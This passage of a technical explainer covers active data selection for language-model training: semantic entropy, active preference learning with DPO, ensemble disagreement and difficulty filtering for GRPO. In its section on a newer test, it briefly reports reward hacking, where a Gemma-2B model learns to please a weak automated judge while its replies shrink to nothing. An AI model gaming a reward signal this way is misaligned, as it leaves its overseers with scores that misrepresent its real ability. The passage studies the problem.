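Length normalisation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. If the four replies above have 40, 48, 44 and 60 tokens, each comes to 0.5 nats per token, so the last reply is longer but no less predictable per token. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this correction assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length. That assumption can fail. In Settles and Craven's tagging tests, per-token entropy did worse than random selection.

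The second fault is that different wordings of one answer count as disagreement. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94 nats, though the model now gives the right city 90% of the time.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures uncertainty about the meaning:

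1. The program samples several answers to the same question.
2. A smaller language model checks each pair of answers. If each answer implies the other in the context of the question, they go into the same group.
3. The program adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the groups.

In the example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. When a model's probabilities aren't available, the program can use each group's share of the sampled answers instead.

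In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. This chance averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for length-normalised entropy.

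The score misses errors that a model repeats every time, for the same reason that ordinary entropy misses confident mistakes. The program can also group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked for the launch date of a television service, it sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, and the program counted these as different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a variant called kernel language entropy, which allows for degrees of similarity between answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distances between their numerical representations, without using a model to check whether one answer implies another.

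Predicting errors is a different task from choosing training data. A complaint may have several good replies that differ in meaning, such as offering a refund or offering a replacement. Its semantic entropy is then high even if the model has nothing left to learn about it. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy computed from a single model is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty about meaning, which is the part that BALD subtracts.

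### Learning from comparisons

A customer's message has no single correct reply, but a person can usually judge which of two replies is better. In preference learning, these comparisons are the labels. A common model gives each reply a reward r and puts the chance that a person prefers the first reply at

$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Many systems train a separate model to predict the rewards, then train the language model to produce replies that earn high ones. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the separate model. It makes preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less probable, and treats the change in a reply's probability as its implied reward:

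$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the reply's probability before this training began, and β is a constant. With β = 0.2, a reply whose log-probability has risen by 5 nats has an implied reward of 1, and one whose log-probability has fallen by 5 nats has an implied reward of −1. The gap of 2 means the model predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer the first reply.

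### Uncertain prompts, then confident comparisons

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) combines the entropy of the replies with this reward gap. The learner draws a large batch of prompts, estimates each one's entropy from eight sampled replies and keeps the quarter or eighth with the highest entropy. It then generates two replies to each remaining prompt and requests comparisons for the 128 pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. After each round, it retrains the original model on all the comparisons collected so far.

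The second step is the reverse of uncertainty sampling. The predicted preference has an entropy of 1 bit at a gap of 0 and 0.53 bits at a gap of 2. The learner requests the comparison with the gap of 2 because confident mistakes cause large corrections in DPO.

The size of the corrections only partly supports this choice. DPO weights each comparison by the probability the model gave to the wrong preference. At a gap of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the model is wrong and 0.12 if it is right, while at a gap of 0 it is always 0.5. Pairs with a gap of 2 therefore get more weight on average than pairs with a gap of 0 only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. Replies with a large gap may also differ more in content, which could be another reason they help.

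Muldrew and colleagues tested two models with about 800 million parameters each, one that completed film reviews and one that summarised posts from Reddit. GPT-4 made the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's text, against the original model's for reviews and against human-written text for summaries:

| Task and number of comparisons | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Both |
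|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing by entropy alone did about as well as choosing at random. The reward gap accounted for most of the improvement. On film reviews, choosing by the gap reached 82% with 256 comparisons, while random choice needed 512 to reach 84%. The gap made no clear difference in the first round, when the model hadn't changed yet and every implied reward was zero. Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the gap alone, since estimating entropy adds complexity for little benefit.

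Later comparisons with this method may not use its original rule. *CoAct* (2026) lists the reward gap among its baselines but picks the pairs with the *smallest* gap, which is the opposite of that rule and is ordinary uncertainty sampling.

### A test with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-step method on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. Training was online, so each new comparison was between replies from the model's current version. The tasks were avoiding harmful replies, giving helpful ones and following general instructions. Several automated judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5, supplied the comparisons.

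Random choice had a higher average win rate than active choice in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time. The same model trained on actively chosen pairs did so 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement by this measure.

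One cycle of choosing data and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with the active method (181 seconds) as with random choice (9 seconds). The extra time matters most when an automated judge supplies cheap labels. If people make the comparisons, a few minutes of computing may be short next to the time they spend, and the lack of improvement in quality is the stronger objection to the active method.

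Active selection did seem to prevent some failures. A model can learn to score well with a weak judge while losing its other abilities. In one run, the replies of Gemma-2B, the most fragile model in the harmlessness test, shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. With two of the judges on this task, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points, while active selection changed it by +0.1 and −0.4 points.

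Each average comes from only three runs, so a single collapsed run can produce most of such a drop. Active selection also did not reliably protect against these drops. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow general instructions from the weakest judge, its accuracy fell by 9.4 points with active selection but rose by 1.1 points with random selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own replies already provide good training pairs, so selection can add little. They caution that they tested only one active method, two public sources of prompts and no model above 7 billion parameters. The amount of data may also matter, because the benefit of active learning usually shrinks as labels accumulate. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 comparisons, while Oh and colleagues used sets of 10,000 examples.

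### Looking for disagreement and variety

A learner can also choose comparisons on which several models disagree. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, did this with an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model, so only the small networks need training. Each network predicts which of two summaries a person will prefer. The learner requests the comparison with the highest value of

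$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,H(X \cup \{x\})$$

U is the BALD score for the comparison. The second term uses entropy to measure how spread out the chosen prompts X are once the candidate x joins them. This term is high for a prompt with few close neighbours and few already chosen prompts near it. The learner updates the term after every pick, so it is less likely to fill a batch with similar prompts.

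The method needed 33% fewer human comparisons than random choice to reach the same quality of prediction on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which its training data did not include. BALD alone gave no benefit on Reddit. About 30% of the prompts in its batches were repeats, while the new method's batches contained almost none for most of the training. The saving on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% as the frozen model grew from 7 billion to 140 billion parameters.

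This result doesn't contradict the one from Oh and colleagues. Melo and colleagues chose from a fixed pool in which some 93,000 comparisons shared about 14,000 prompts, so avoiding repeats helped a lot. They also measured how well the networks predicted human preferences, but did not train a language model to write better summaries. The variety term may favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered far from everything else. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar ensemble to estimate each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, then uses both to choose which replies to compare.

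### Problems that the model solves half the time

Some tasks need no human judge. If the company's model works out refunds from order records, a program can check each amount. In reinforcement learning on such problems, the model attempts each one several times, and training makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. An attempt with reward r_i, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, gets the score

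$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A useful problem is therefore one with mixed results. For a success rate p and G attempts, the chance of mixed results is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that eight attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, 94% if its success rate is 30%, and 34% if it is 5%. This chance falls as the success rate moves away from 50% in either direction, as does the entropy of a single attempt's outcome, and the two measures rank problems in the same order.

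The entropy of the model's text can rank problems very differently from the entropy of their outcomes. If eight attempts to calculate a refund produce eight different wrong amounts, their semantic entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight samples, but they give GRPO no training signal. Some training methods reward entropy in the model's outputs to keep it trying varied solutions, which is also different from choosing problems with uncertain outcomes.

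In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had models attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and kept only problems with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The average score on five tests rose from 26.3% without a filter to 30.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 39.6% to 41.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Dropping only the problems that a model solved on every attempt or failed on every attempt raised the averages to 27.3% and 39.9%.

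Filters that removed only easy or only hard problems did worse than no filter, with the smaller model scoring 23.8% to 25.9%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. On one of the five tests, one more correct answer raised the smaller model's score by about 3.3 points, and so raised its five-test average by about 0.7 points.

The researchers also argue from theory that the best success rate, p, is 50%. They state that the distance between the starting model and the ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This inequality is wrong at p = 0.5. With β = 0.1, their exact formula gives a distance of 4.3 nats, well below the claimed minimum of 12.5. The same formula gives a larger distance, 6.7 nats, at p = 0.1. The case for the middle range therefore depends on the mixed results and the experiments.

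### Predicting success rates before the attempts

Filtering problems after the model has attempted them discards many of the attempts. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses earlier attempts to estimate a probability distribution for each problem's success rate. Older attempts get less weight because the model has changed since. The method draws a rate for each problem from its distribution and trains on the problems whose drawn rates are closest to 50%. Because the draw is random, problems with little history also have a chance of being selected.

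A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8% on five mathematics tests with this prediction method, 48.6% with random problems and 52.0% with filtering after the attempts. Filtering needed 2.9 million attempts, while the other two methods needed 737,000 each. Prediction therefore achieved nearly all of filtering's gain over random problems with about a quarter of the attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, averaging 62.2% with prediction, 59.3% with random problems and 62.4% with filtering.

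At the start of training, there are no earlier attempts from which to estimate a problem's success rate, p. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) has a smaller model try every problem 16 times and uses its success rates as initial estimates. It then ranks problems by the chance of mixed results, averaged over the uncertainty about p. With eight attempts, a problem known to have a 50% success rate scores 0.99. A problem about which nothing is known also has an estimated success rate of 50%, but it scores only 0.78 because the true rate may be close to 0% or 100%.

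This reverses the usual preference in active learning, where a coin known to be fair isn't worth another flip. In GRPO, the model learns from random variation between its attempts at a prompt, so a prompt it is known to solve about half the time is the better choice.

Over 16 runs, the initial estimates cut the number of problems with uniform results in the first ten training steps by 55%, compared with the same method started without them. Final accuracy was about the same. When Sha and colleagues added the estimates to a method that filters after the attempts, the number of attempts fell by 10.6%, or about 875 per run, with no change in average accuracy. Preparing the estimates took 4,000 attempts by the smaller model, so it is worthwhile mainly when several training runs can share them.

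All of these methods depend on noisy estimates. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time on average has a 17% chance of failing eight times in a row, which would make the problem look impossible. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that repeated measurements can put the same problem on different sides of a difficulty threshold even when the model hasn't changed. Success rates on problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable did improve with training, about a third as fast as on the others. It is therefore safer for the company to retest apparently impossible refund problems occasionally than to delete them after one bad round.

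Hard problems may also be useful in other ways. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trains on one easy problem paired with one hard one, instead of looking for problems of medium difficulty.
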